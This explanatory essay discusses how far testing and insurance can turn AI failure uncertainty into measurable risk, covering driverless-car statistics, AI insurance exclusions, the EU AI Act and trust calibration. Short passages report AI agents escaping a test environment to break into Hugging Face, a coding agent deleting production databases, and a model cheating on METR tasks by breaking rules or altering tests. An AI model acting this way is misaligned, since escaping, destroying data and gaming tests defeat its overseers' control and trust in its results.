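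The failure was in the queue for help, which grew because so many cars needed it at once, so those 7,000 crossings are weaker evidence than they seem. A car that crosses a dark junction on an ordinary day does not test the queue. For this kind of failure, a trial is a citywide power cut, and a fleet may go through only one or two of those in years. With so few trials, 3/n is no longer accurate, and we have to solve (1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05 directly. If a fleet had been through two power cuts without trouble, the upper bound on its chance of trouble in the next would be 78%, even if it had driven hundreds of millions of miles in between.

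### Failures too rare for testing

Two papers from 1993 had already explained why testing cannot show that failures are extremely rare. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered aircraft control software, for which engineers wanted a chance of catastrophic failure of about one in a billion per hour. By the rule of three, showing this would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Testing a thousand machines at once would still take more than three centuries.

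Engineers had hoped to avoid this problem by having separate teams write several versions of a program. If each version failed once in 100,000 hours and the failures were independent, two versions would very rarely fail together. Butler and Finelli answered that independence is an assumption that needs testing. In earlier experiments, programmers working separately had tended to make mistakes in handling the same difficult inputs. Showing that two versions hardly ever fail together also takes as much testing as showing that one version hardly ever fails.

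Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what a clean record says about the future. Suppose a system has run for a time t without failing, and the assessor began by treating every failure rate as equally plausible. Her probability that it will run for a further time s without failing is

t / (t + s)

When s equals t, this is one half. So if some kind of failure has not appeared in Waymo's 271 million miles, and nobody has other evidence about it, the chance that it will not appear in the next 271 million is 50%. At the pace of early 2026, the fleet would cover that distance in about 16 months. To be 99% sure of avoiding the failure over some distance, the assessor would need a record without that failure 99 times as long as the distance.

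Littlewood and Strigini thought other kinds of evidence, such as good engineering practice and mathematical proof, could add confidence, but not nearly enough to support a claim like one failure in a billion hours. They suggested that for some uses it would be wiser not to build a system that has to be so reliable.

### Starting from some confidence

An assessor may have good reasons to think a car is safe before it drives in public, such as design reviews and the results of millions of simulated journeys. A Bayesian can combine these with the road record, but she must first decide how likely she thinks each possible failure rate is. The hospital's choice between the doctor and the model showed how much can depend on that decision.

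In 2011, Peter Bishop, Littlewood and other colleagues set out conservative Bayesian inference, which requires her to state only how confident she is that the rate is below some low figure. From all the distributions of belief that fit this statement, the method then uses the one that leads to the most pessimistic conclusion. Xingyu Zhao and co-authors, including Strigini, applied it to driverless cars in 2019 as a partial answer to Kalra and Paddock.

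Suppose that before any road testing she is 90% confident that a car's death rate is no more than a tenth of 1.09 per 100 million miles. She wants to be 95% confident that it does not exceed 1.09. The most pessimistic distribution puts the whole 90% at exactly a tenth, the worst rate that her statement allows. It puts the other 10% just above 1.09, where an unsafe car is hardest to tell from a safe one. Writing p for 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and ε for a tenth of that, her remaining doubt after n miles without a death is

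0.1e^(−np) / [0.1e^(−np) + 0.9e^(−nε)]

This falls to 5% after about 76 million miles, compared with 275 million under the rule of three.

| Confidence before testing that the rate is at most a tenth of 1.09 | Miles without a death needed for 95% confidence that it is at most 1.09 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 300 million |
| 75% | 188 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
| 95% | None |

The method saves a lot of driving if she is already fairly confident, and none if she is only 50% confident. The result depends almost entirely on the 90%, which is an estimate in Knight's sense because no count of past cases produces it. The method keeps her from choosing a convenient distribution, but she can still be too sure of the design reviews.

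A single death can also leave her with no calculated confidence. She stated that the rate is at most a tenth of 1.09, which allows it to be zero. After a death, the most pessimistic distribution is one that had put the 90% at a rate of zero, which the death rules out. To keep any confidence, she would have had to say beforehand that no car is perfect and give the lowest rate she thought possible. The method, at least in this simple form, still requires stable software and independent failures, so she cannot use it to predict how the fleet will cope with its next power cut.

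### Odds for some failures

Waymo's cars have driven enough miles to turn uncertainty into risk for some kinds of failure. The risk of injury crashes is now measurable enough that the company and its critics can argue about whether they are 80% or 85% rarer than with human drivers. These figures hold for surface streets in the cities where Waymo operates, as long as new software is no worse than old. Uncertainty about deaths has not yet been fully turned into risk, though a few hundred million more miles may be enough. More miles of ordinary driving will hardly help measure the risk of failures that affect many cars at once or that arise in conditions the fleet has rarely met.

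At Waymo's overall rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, a five-mile ride has about a one in 300,000 chance of ending in a crash that hurts somebody. A passenger who knows this figure and reads a book until she arrives trusts the car in Nguyen's sense, because she has stopped questioning whether it will drive safely. She may also trust the company in Cohen's sense, if she relies on its undertaking to carry her with due care. If the car injures her because managers put off repairing a fault they knew about, they have wronged her, just as the careless belayer wronged the climber.

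Another passenger may know the same odds and ride only because he finds them acceptable. By Cohen's test he is betting, and a longer record would not mean that he trusts the fleet.

A defender of the uncertainty requirement can point out that the record doesn't give the passenger odds for the next citywide emergency, and nobody else can either, so perhaps that is what she trusts the company about. She does need to trust it more there, because she depends on it to notice new kinds of failure, report them honestly and take the cars off the road if necessary. But the requirement then implies that on a single ride, with no change in her behavior, she is betting that the car will not injure her in ordinary traffic and trusting it to cope in a blackout.

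## Insurers and the EU AI Act, which must treat AI failures as risks

A company that insures a fleet of driverless taxis has to estimate how likely a citywide power cut is, because it must set a price before anything goes wrong, while a passenger can ride without making that estimate. European regulators face a similar demand, since the European Union's AI Act defines risk partly by the probability of harm. If institutions like these can obtain reliable probabilities for an AI system's failures, the impossibility version of the uncertainty requirement implies that nobody can trust that system.

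### How a premium is built

An insurer begins with how often it expects claims and how large it expects them to be. Suppose it covers 10,000 firms for a year, and each has a 1% chance of an AI failure that costs $1 million. Frequency times severity gives the pure premium, which is $10,000 per firm. The insurer then adds a loading for its expenses, its profit and the chance of a bad year:

premium = frequency × severity × (1 + loading)

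With a loading of 30%, each firm pays $13,000 and the insurer collects $130 million. If the failures are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, and it will receive more than 130 in fewer than one year in 500.

Now suppose that all 10,000 firms use the same language model, and that the 1% is the chance of a defect that costs every one of them $1 million. The pure premium is still $10,000. But in most years nobody claims, and about once a century the insurer owes $10 billion. It has to hold nearly that much capital to be able to pay. If investors want 8% a year for putting that capital at risk, the premium rises to about $83,000, even though each firm still faces the same chance of the same loss.

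Real failures lie somewhere between these extremes. If r is the correlation between any two firms' losses and n is the number of firms, the average claim per firm has a standard deviation of

$99,500 × √[(1 − r)/n + r]

This measures how far the average typically strays from the expected $10,000.

| Correlation | 100 firms | 10,000 firms | 1,000,000 firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $9,950 | $995 | $100 |
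| 0.001 | $10,400 | $3,300 | $3,150 |
| 0.01 | $14,000 | $10,000 | $9,950 |

If claims are uncorrelated, the insurer can make its results as steady as it likes by adding customers. But with a correlation of only 0.01, the average claim varies by as much as the whole pure premium, and having a hundred times as many customers hardly reduces that variation.

Insurers worry about AI because one error could cause many losses at once. An executive at the broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 10,000 claims from one AI provider's error, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). Nuclear power raised a similar problem in the 1950s. Artzt and deVadoss's *Agentic AI and the law* notes that no insurer would offer unlimited cover for a reactor accident, and Congress responded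 with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957.

But in the example, everyone knew that the chance of a defect was 1%. An insurer can have good reason to refuse a risk even when it knows the exact odds, so a refusal alone is not evidence that the uncertainty can't be calculated.

### What underwriters charge for ambiguity

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and Insurance* (1989), Robin Hogarth and Howard Kunreuther reported that actuaries asked for higher premiums when the probability of a loss was ambiguous, and that the difference shrank as the loss became more likely. In a survey they published with Jacqueline Meszaros in 1993, underwriters priced hypothetical risks such as earthquake damage. When the probability was ambiguous and the size of the loss was uncertain, their average premiums were between 1.43 and 1.77 times those for a well-specified risk. At those ratios, the $13,000 premium would rise to between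 about $18,600 and $23,000.

Laure Cabantous found in 2007 that the source of the ambiguity also matters. The 78 French actuaries she surveyed charged more for ambiguous risks than for known ones. They charged even more when experts disagreed, with one putting the risk at 0.5% and another at 1.5%, than when both gave a range of 0.5% to 1.5%. In her later study with Kunreuther and others, American insurers also charged more for disagreement than for a shared range when covering floods and hurricanes, but did the reverse for fire.

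These professionals answered questionnaires with no money at stake, but they had a reason to charge more that doesn't depend on the dislike of ambiguity that economists measure in trust games. An insurer that has the wrong probability for one firm probably has it wrong for all of them. Suppose the true chance of a failure is equally likely to be 0.5% or 1.5%. The insurer of the 10,000 firms still expects 100 claims on average, but it will get about 50 or about 150. With a 30% loading, its chance of losing money is now nearly one half. Ambiguity about a shared probability has the same effect as correlation between failures, even if the failures are independent once the probability is fixed.

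The underwriters in these studies could still set a price. Each scenario specified the kind of loss they were covering, so their situation was closer to Ellsberg's urn than to Savage's large world.

### The exclusions

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that three American insurers, AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley, had asked regulators for permission to exclude liabilities arising from AI. PYMNTS's *Insurers Uneasy About Covering Corporate AI Risks* relays the report and AIG's reply that it had filed the exclusions but "has no plans to implement them at this time". Berkley offers an "absolute" exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals. It would bar claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, even when a customer fails to notice that someone else's material came from AI.

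Verisk, whose standard policy wording many American insurers use, issued three optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. The broadest removes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from a firm's general liability cover. Another removes only personal and advertising injury, which includes harms such as defamation. The third applies to injury and damage from a firm's products or finished work.

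It is unclear how many insurers use them. Artzt and deVadoss state that most large insurers have adopted this wording or something broader. But Joe Lam, who helped write the forms at Verisk, told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that he did not know how many had. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* cites a report by The Information that state regulators approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI. Approval only gives an insurer the option to exclude AI, as AIG's statement shows.

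That July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents of their own. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the market's reaction as "once again exclusion", citing Verisk's confirmation that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents. But Verisk confirmed this on 10 July, eleven days before OpenAI acknowledged its part in the attack, so it can't have been reacting to the news.

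By contrast, Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies*, which draws on interviews with executives and analysts in August, reports that cyber insurers were mostly clarifying how their existing wording applies to AI. Some were discussing exclusions for a failure that hits many organisations at once, or for an agent that works as designed and makes a costly decision. The law firm Stewarts likewise reports in *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) that exclusions affecting a victim in Hugging Face's position are not yet common. The business whose agent did the damage may find it harder to claim.

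Even a policy that mentions AI may pay little or nothing. Infosecurity Magazine describes $5 million policies that pay only $500,000 on an AI claim. It also reports that a coding agent at the company PocketOS deleted the production databases in nine seconds. The agent had valid credentials, so nobody had broken in, and many cyber policies pay only after a break-in.

### Cover with a limit

Other insurers do sell cover for AI failures. Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, has offered a product named aiSure since 2018. The insurer and the customer agree on a target for an AI system, such as a maximum error rate, and the policy pays if the system misses it. For example, Munich Re evaluated an AI tool that screens mortgage applications and now covers it.

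Suppose the agreed maximum error rate is 2% and the tool made errors in 1.5% of 10,000 past applications. If new applications resemble the old ones, the insurer can calculate how likely the tool is to exceed the limit next year and set its premium accordingly. The main danger is that new applications will differ from the old ones (a distribution shift), which would affect all of them together. Because the trigger depends only on the error rate, a strange error counts the same as an ordinary one. The insurer can therefore calculate its own exposure without knowing what the errors will be like.

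Armilla, backed by two syndicates at the Lloyd's insurance market, sells cover for AI hallucinations and poor performance, up to $25 million per customer. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million. OpenAI reportedly has at most $300 million of cover and faces claims worth billions.

A limit caps what an insurer can lose, so it can quote a price even when the evidence doesn't settle the probability of a loss. Suppose its best guess is that a customer has a 1% chance of using up a $25 million limit in a year, but it can't rule out 4%. The pure premium is $250,000 on the best guess and $1 million in the worst case. If the insurer follows Ellsberg's rule and weighs the two equally, it charges $625,000 before expenses.

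Some insurers cover only the part of an AI loss they can calculate, so the customer still bears the rest. QBE, an Australian insurer, covers some fines under the EU AI Act but caps the payout at 2.5% of the policy's limit, according to *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits* in Tom's Hardware. On a policy with a €10 million limit, QBE would pay at most €250,000, while the Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Chubb covers some AI incidents but not "widespread" ones.

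### Missing data or incalculable uncertainty

Insurers often judge a new risk by nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at Swiss Re, set out in 1982. The criteria include how random the losses are, how large they could become, and whether the law allows insurers to cover them. The Geneva Association (2025), the insurance industry's research body, concluded that generative AI does worst on the maximum possible loss, the average loss, and the information that customers have and insurers lack.

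The maximum loss is hard to estimate mainly because of correlation, and the average loss mainly because of the data. CSIS illustrates the second problem with losses that range from 812 Canadian dollars, over false information from Air Canada's chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The list mixes different kinds of loss, which makes a stable average hard to find. It even includes $25 million that criminals took from the engineering firm Arup by impersonating its executives with deepfakes, which was not a failure of Arup's own AI. Sorting the cases into classes, as Knight's insurer did with buildings, would remove some of the spread.

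A firm may know which model it uses, for what, and how carefully its staff check the output, while its insurer has to inspect the firm or take its word. This difference in information does not show that nobody could know the odds, either. In a 2025 survey of 144 people in the Lloyd's market, most answers rested on opinion because insurers collected so little data on customers' use of AI. Having to take a customer's word gives an insurer an occasion for trust, but many insurers ask for verification or decline the business.

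Past cases also support the view that data are missing. Bloomberg Government's *Policyholders Should Negotiate to Limit AI Exclusions at Renewal* notes that insurers first responded to Covid-19, cryptocurrency and the long-lasting chemicals PFAS with broad exclusions. Cyber insurance began in the late 1990s with narrow policies and took about 20 years to mature, as large data breaches produced the claims insurers needed to set prices.

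More years of data may not make all AI losses predictable. The Actuary's *Insights* gives two reasons why generative AI losses are hard to predict. Historical data are scarce, and losses can come from "unique and unforeseen interactions". A longer record of old interactions may be of little help in predicting new ones. Developers also replace their models every few months, so a claims history can go out of date before it is long enough to use. Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, concluded in June 2026 that uninformative benchmarks and restricted access to the newest models leave insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk". But here again, developers could ease the restriction by letting insurers run tests.

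What insurers accept helps to separate these explanations. The cyber insurer Mosaic covers some software enhanced with AI but refuses to cover large language models, which its head of European cyber insurance called "too much of a black box". Munich Re measures performance on a defined task. Scarce data alone should make a new tool for a narrow task about as hard to insure as a new general-purpose assistant. But an insurer can test the narrow tool on a few thousand past cases, whereas nobody knows which cases would fairly represent what people will ask the assistant to do. The exclusions are therefore good evidence of missing data, correlation and unverifiable customers, but only weak evidence of incalculable uncertainty, except perhaps for general-purpose systems.

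Insurance for narrow tools counts against the impossibility version of the uncertainty requirement. A couple applying for a mortgage may trust their bank to assess them fairly without knowing that it uses a screening tool whose error rate Munich Re has measured. The impossibility version implies that they can't be trusting the bank about such errors, because an insurer knows how often they occur. Yet the insurance protects the bank, not the couple. If the bank knew that the tool mishandled applications like theirs and used it anyway, it would wrong them, whatever the insurer knew.

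### From trustworthy AI to acceptable risk

An insurer can decline a customer, but the European Union had to write rules even for systems that no insurer would cover. It began with the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which the European Commission's expert group published in April 2019. The guidelines define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and list seven requirements, including human oversight, privacy, fairness and accountability. Only one, technical robustness and safety, mainly concerns how often a system fails. The glossary concedes that people do not usually speak of trusting machines, and applies the idea to the people and processes behind a system as well.

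One stated purpose of the AI Act of 2024 is to promote "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, and its preamble refers back to the guidelines. Article 3 defines 68 terms, but "trustworthy" is not among them. The second term is "risk", defined as a combination of "the probability of an occurrence of harm" and the severity of that harm. European law on medical devices defines risk in nearly the same words.

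Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants or decides who can get a loan, to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider must also estimate the risks that could arise in normal use or from foreseeable misuse. It then has to reduce the risks until it judges what remains acceptable, and test the system against measures and "probabilistic thresholds" that it chose beforehand. Once the system is in use, the provider must also evaluate any further risks that monitoring reveals.

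While the Act was still a proposal, the legal scholars Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued that the EU was confusing trustworthiness with the acceptability of risks. Their article, *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act*, reconstructs the EU's reasoning roughly as follows: if regulation keeps the risks of AI acceptable, AI will be trustworthy, citizens will trust it and more of them will use it. After reviewing research on trust in public institutions and AI, they conclude that the EU's picture of trust is too simple. People's trust depends on much besides a regulator's judgment of risk, so they may trust a system that doesn't deserve it or distrust one that does.

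The Act's procedure partly supports their objection. For most kinds of high-risk system outside regulated products, the provider assesses its own compliance. A job applicant who hears that a screening system is trustworthy may therefore learn little more than that its maker considers the remaining risk acceptable. She might reasonably ask who bears that risk and whether anyone consulted them.

*The epistemologies of trust* (2026) traces such disputes to different worldviews. It contrasts a technocratic view, which treats trust as a matter of measurement, with three others, including one that treats trust as a social contract. The Act's definition of risk fits the technocratic view, and the 2019 guidelines draw on both it and the social-contract view. None of this is an argument for incalculable uncertainty, because even with perfect statistics the applicant would not know whether her interests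 counted.

### Probabilities that nobody can supply

In *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty*, the philosophers Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati criticize the Act's concept of risk on different grounds. They read the definition in Article 3 as assuming that somebody can put a meaningful probability on each harm. They divide risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. With an earthquake, the hazard is the shaking, exposure is the people and buildings in the area, and vulnerability depends on things like building standards and evacuation plans.

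They argue that all three may be impossible to estimate for a general-purpose AI system. People use such a system for tasks its makers did not have in mind, so nobody can list every malfunction and misuse. The number of users keeps changing, and nobody can assess how vulnerable they are without knowing who they are and what they will do. Even a foreseeable misuse may have no usable probability. For example, before a language model is in wide use, the three authors don't see how to estimate the probability that somebody will trick it into writing malicious software.

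Once the system is in wide use, a company can count attempts to write malicious software, and its uncertainty about that misuse begins to turn into risk. Zanotti and colleagues also mention that data are missing because the technology is new and often proprietary. Their stronger point is that the list of possible uses stays open. They don't claim this of every AI system, and they accept that someone might be able to assess a system built on explicit rules and used in a controlled setting.

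Article 9 partly allows for an open list of risks, because providers must keep looking for new ones after a system is on the market. But it requires them to plan for reasonably foreseeable risks, and they can foresee strange errors only vaguely, without being able to estimate their probability or severity.

### Using estimates anyway

A regulator still has to decide whether people may use the system, which means judging whether the harm is tolerable, even if nobody puts a number on it. An estimate makes that judgement easier to challenge. If a provider predicts five serious failures a year and fifty happen, the prediction was clearly wrong. It is harder to show that a provider was wrong if it promised only "trustworthy" AI.

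A rough estimate of the failure rate is often enough because, as with the bank loan, it only has to show whether the rate is above or below a threshold. Suppose a city's software for sorting benefit claims saves €4 per claim, and a wrong refusal does €2,000 of harm. The software is then worth using if it wrongly refuses fewer than one claim in 500. If the evidence can't rule out a rate as high as one in 100, the city could have a clerk check every refusal until it knows more. Severity is harder to estimate than this example suggests, because the Act also protects fundamental rights, and there is no agreed monetary value for the harm of discrimination.

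Engineers already have ways to handle risks whose probability they cannot estimate. Under ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, manufacturers who cannot estimate the probability of a harm are to list its possible consequences and control the risk on that basis. Under IEC 62304, a related standard for medical software, they have had to assume that the software will fail. Both approaches use severity without inventing a probability. They don't help with a harm that nobody has thought of, but they show that a regulator can define risk by probability and severity without committing to false precision.

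False precision is dangerous. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, notes that insurers who covered financial instruments before 2008 lost heavily, and that governments had to rescue some of them. It still recommends that insurers make sound risk management a condition of cover rather than exclude AI. That seems right for narrow systems, whose owners can show an insurer test results. For general-purpose systems, an insurer or regulator would do better to give a range, state what the estimate leaves out, and limit the possible damage in ways that don't depend on the estimate.

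### The duties in force

Article 9 does not apply yet. An amending law known as the AI Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules for high-risk systems were due to start. It postponed those rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products such as medical devices.

| Duties under the AI Act | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices, such as social scoring | February 2025 |
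| Rules for general-purpose models | August 2025 |
| Transparency rules | August 2026 |
| New bans on AI-generated child abuse material and "nudifier" apps | December 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, including Article 9 | December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | August 2028 |

The European Commission has also withdrawn a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, that would have made it easier for victims to claim damages.

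Oddly, the postponement means that developers must assess risks first for the systems for which Zanotti and colleagues think probabilities are hardest to find. Rules already in force require the developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms that could spread through society. The maker of a narrow tool for screening loan applications could measure the tool's error rate in an afternoon, but has until December 2027 before Article 9 requires an estimate of its risks.

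## An AI assistant in a situation nobody can fully list

A bank can test a loan-screening tool on past applications because it knows what the tool will have to do, but people often bring a general-purpose assistant problems they have not fully worked out themselves. Benk and Sokol give the example of a hiker who reaches a fork in an unfamiliar trail. Fog hides both paths and a thunderstorm is coming. She asks an AI tool trained on hiking data, which recommends the left path because it is shorter and should take less time. The path is shorter, but it has no trees to shelter her. The storm gets worse, and she slips on the wet ground and injures her head.

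The tool was right about distance, and it might have an excellent record on such questions. But the hiker needed to get through the storm unhurt, and the length of the path was only one consideration. She could also have waited for the fog to lift, turned back or called someone more experienced. Benk and Sokol ask whether her choice was good because the recommendation was sound or bad because she got hurt, and whether the doctor treating her would give the same answer as the tool's designer.

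Much depends on what she trusted the tool to do. If she trusted it only to name the shorter path, it didn't let her down, any more than an accurate map would have. Nobody could calculate her chance of injury, but that differs from her chance of being let down by the tool. A mountain guide who had agreed to get her off the mountain safely, and sent her the same way without checking the weather, would have let her down. Incalculable uncertainty therefore bears on trust when someone hands over the whole problem, as people do when they ask an assistant to sort something out and leave the details to it. Nobody can list all the ways the assistant might fail them, so this case supports the uncertainty requirement better than the rope or the taxi does.

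### Matching trust to performance

Much research on AI advice pursues trust calibration, which means matching users' reliance on a system to its reliability. The idea comes from research on operators of industrial automation, and later writers usually trace it to a 2004 article by John Lee and Katrina See. Suppose a tool is right 80% of the time. An operator who believes it is right 95% of the time will skip checks she should make. An operator who believes the tool is right 60% of the time and that she is right 70% of the time will ignore it, although she would do better to follow it. Peters and Visser (2023), in *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, call the first mistake overtrust and the second disuse. They cite an early finding that operators did not use automation when they trusted themselves more.

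Peters and Visser quote a definition from this research that places trust in "a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". They explain "uncertainty" here as risk, so despite its wording, the definition does not express the uncertainty requirement. Calibrating trust also requires finding out how reliable the system is, and an operator whose trust is perfectly calibrated knows the odds. Researchers who aim for calibration must therefore think that a person can know the odds and still trust.

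The goal has spread well beyond factories. Benk, Kerstan and colleagues (2023), in *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI*, reviewed 1,156 empirical studies, most of which still used exploratory methods. For calibration, they cite works including *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2021), which defines the idea more exactly. It says that a person trusts a model to keep a particular contract if she believes the model can keep it and accepts being vulnerable to what the model does. The contract can cover anything a user might count on, such as correct answers or equal treatment of two groups, but somebody has to state it explicitly.

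Jacovi and colleagues make risk a precondition of trust in AI, and by "risk" they mean an unwelcome event that is possible but not certain. A loan officer trusts a credit score only if a wrong score would hurt him and he realises that the score might be wrong. A known error rate of exactly 2% meets this condition, and so does an unknown one. Like Simmel's account, their precondition rules out certainty but allows known odds.

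They call trust warranted when the model's ability to keep the contract causes it. To test this, an experimenter can measure how much people trust a model, make the model worse and measure again. If people trusted the model because of its polished interface, their trust will stay the same, which shows that it was unwarranted even if the original model was good.

A single accuracy figure is also a poor basis for calibration. Suppose a model answers two equally common kinds of yes-or-no questions, and is right 90% of the time on the first kind and 10% on the second. Its overall accuracy is only 50%, but a user who can tell the two kinds apart can be right 90% of the time by accepting its answers to the first and reversing its answers to the second. For the same reason, Jacovi and colleagues hold that a test justifies trust only if the test cases resemble those the user will meet.

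### What calibration takes for granted

Benk and Sokol accept calibration for small worlds, where someone can list the options and their outcomes. They object to using it in large worlds, first because it requires known right answers. A surveyor can check which path is shorter, but the hiker took only one path, so nobody can check which would have kept her safe.

Benk and Sokol's objection is too strong, because people can score a prediction without knowing what would have happened otherwise. Suppose a tool says that 5% of hikers who take the left path in a storm get hurt. A mountain rescue team that keeps records for long enough can check that figure. But few hikers reach that fork in a storm, so the team would have to pool them with hikers on other paths, which raises the climber's question about which class her old rope belonged to. To compare the two paths, the team would also need to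 know how similar hikers fared on the right-hand one. The objection therefore holds where cases are rare or nobody tries the alternative.

Calibration also needs a fixed benchmark, but an assistant can change what its user believes and wants. Suppose a couple ask for help finding a house near good schools, and after a week of conversation they care more about having a garden. If they buy a house with a large garden and are delighted, it is hard to say whether the assistant served them well or changed their standard for judging its help. Human advisers have the same effect, and Benk and Sokol note that people often form their preferences while deciding. A researcher who scores users on isolated recommendations with fixed answers will not observe this change.

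Finally, calibration assumes a fixed set of options. The tool compared two paths, so calibration can only measure whether the hiker should have believed that comparison, which left out waiting for the fog to lift. Benk and Sokol cite the decision researchers Gideon Keren and Wändi Bruine de Bruin for the view that a decision is nearly trivial once someone has set out its structure. That is too strong, since the hospital's choice between a doctor and a model had a clear structure and was still difficult, but it fits the hiker, whose mistake, if she made one, came before she compared the paths. This is the strongest objection to calibration, because no amount of data about the two paths would answer it.

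### A reply from decision theory

Benk and Sokol consider the reply that calibration only needs a better definition. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, offer one. Researchers usually say that someone relies appropriately if she accepts correct advice and rejects incorrect advice, which blames her for bad luck. Guo and colleagues instead define her reliance as the probability that she follows the AI when the two of them disagree:

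reliance = Pr(she chooses the AI's answer | her own answer is different)

They compare her results with those of an ideal user who has the same information, and divide the shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

Suppose a user and a tool disagree about 100 yes-or-no questions. Sixty of the questions are of a familiar kind, and the tool is right on 90% of those. It is right on only 40% of the other 40.

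| User | When she follows the tool | Expected right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the tool | Never | 30 |
| Always follows it | On all 100 | 70 |
| Ideal | On the 60 familiar questions | 78 |
| Best possible with 80% reliance | On the 60 familiar questions and 20 others | 74 |
| Actual | On 52 familiar questions and 28 others | 66 |

The actual user gets 12 fewer correct answers than the ideal user. She loses four because she follows the tool 80 times rather than 60, and eight because she follows it on the wrong questions. If someone persuaded her to follow it less often without helping her choose when, she might not get any more answers right.

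Guo and colleagues found this pattern in an earlier experiment, in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI's help. The original researchers had suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. People did follow it too often, but this hurt their performance only slightly, and most of the drop in their performance came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Those who saw the model's accuracy were better at choosing when to follow it than those who saw a heatmap explaining its prediction.

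Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that an experiment can show a participant's decision is bad only if she knows which states are possible, what she can do and how the experimenters will score her. She also needs enough information about the probabilities to work out her best response. Of 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that drew conclusions about people's failings, only ten met this standard in at least one condition.

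Hullman and colleagues' standard for a good decision does not depend on how the decision turns out. A person who takes an umbrella because the forecast made rain likely has not made a mistake if the day stays dry. Likewise, the hiker's injury doesn't show that she chose badly, so Hullman and colleagues agree with their critics on this point.

Benk and Sokol answer that both papers assume known payoffs and a best possible choice, so the papers' methods work only after somebody has defined the decision. The limits that both papers acknowledge support this objection. Guo and colleagues let the user choose only between her own answer and the AI's, so their method cannot represent a hiker who was inclined to go right, got a recommendation to go left, and sat down to wait. Hullman and colleagues write that extrapolating from an experiment to the real world "will always be a leap of faith".

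The reply from decision theory succeeds against careless experiments. A researcher who says that hikers rely too much on their phones has to say how much reliance would be right, whether or not the hikers' situation can be fully listed. The reply doesn't help the hiker herself, though. An analyst could add "wait" and "turn back" to her options and score her again, and each addition would improve the analysis, but he couldn't know when the list was complete.

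Benk and Sokol propose that AI should help people at higher levels, by suggesting how to approach a decision or working out goals and options with them. This is plausible, but they report no test of it. It would also create a new need for calibration, since a hiker who asks an assistant to list her options has to judge how likely it is to leave out an important one. Researchers could measure such omissions by comparing the assistant's lists with those that experienced guides had drawn up for past cases, though the next case might call for something none of the guides had considered.

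### Three results for one agent

Measuring AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps, involves a related difficulty. In June, the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) tried to measure how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could manage. METR gives models software tasks and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Task length is measured by how long a person would need, not how long the model runs (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

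METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. Cheating includes breaking a task's rules or exploiting a loophole. The test result depended almost entirely on how METR treated those attempts, according to figures reported by R&D World.

| Treatment of attempts that involved cheating | Task length at which Sol succeeds half the time |
|---|---|
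| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that leaving out the attempts meant losing data from some of the most informative tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of the suite's 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer to begin with.

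The interval around the middle figure runs from less than two working days to more than five years of full-time work, yet it excludes 11.3 hours, the result of METR's usual rule. A confidence interval covers the uncertainty that remains after the testers have decided how to treat cheating, and here that decision was also uncertain.

A user can still infer something from the three figures, but she first has to choose the one that suits her purpose. If she asks for a program that passes certain tests and the agent alters the tests, she gets nothing she can use, so she should count cheating as failure and start from 11.3 hours. That figure isn't a safe minimum, because the true one is lower if METR missed some of the cheating. It could also be higher, because a model that took a shortcut might have finished the task honestly if no shortcut had been available.

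The figures also matter less for short tasks than for long ones. Suppose, as a simplification, that the odds of success halve whenever the task length doubles. The odds then equal the 50% length divided by the length of her task.

| Time the task would take a person | Chance of success if the 50% length is 11.3 hours | If it is 71 hours | If it is 270 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 96% | 99% | 99.8% |
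| 2 hours | 85% | 97% | 99% |
| 40 hours | 22% | 64% | 87% |

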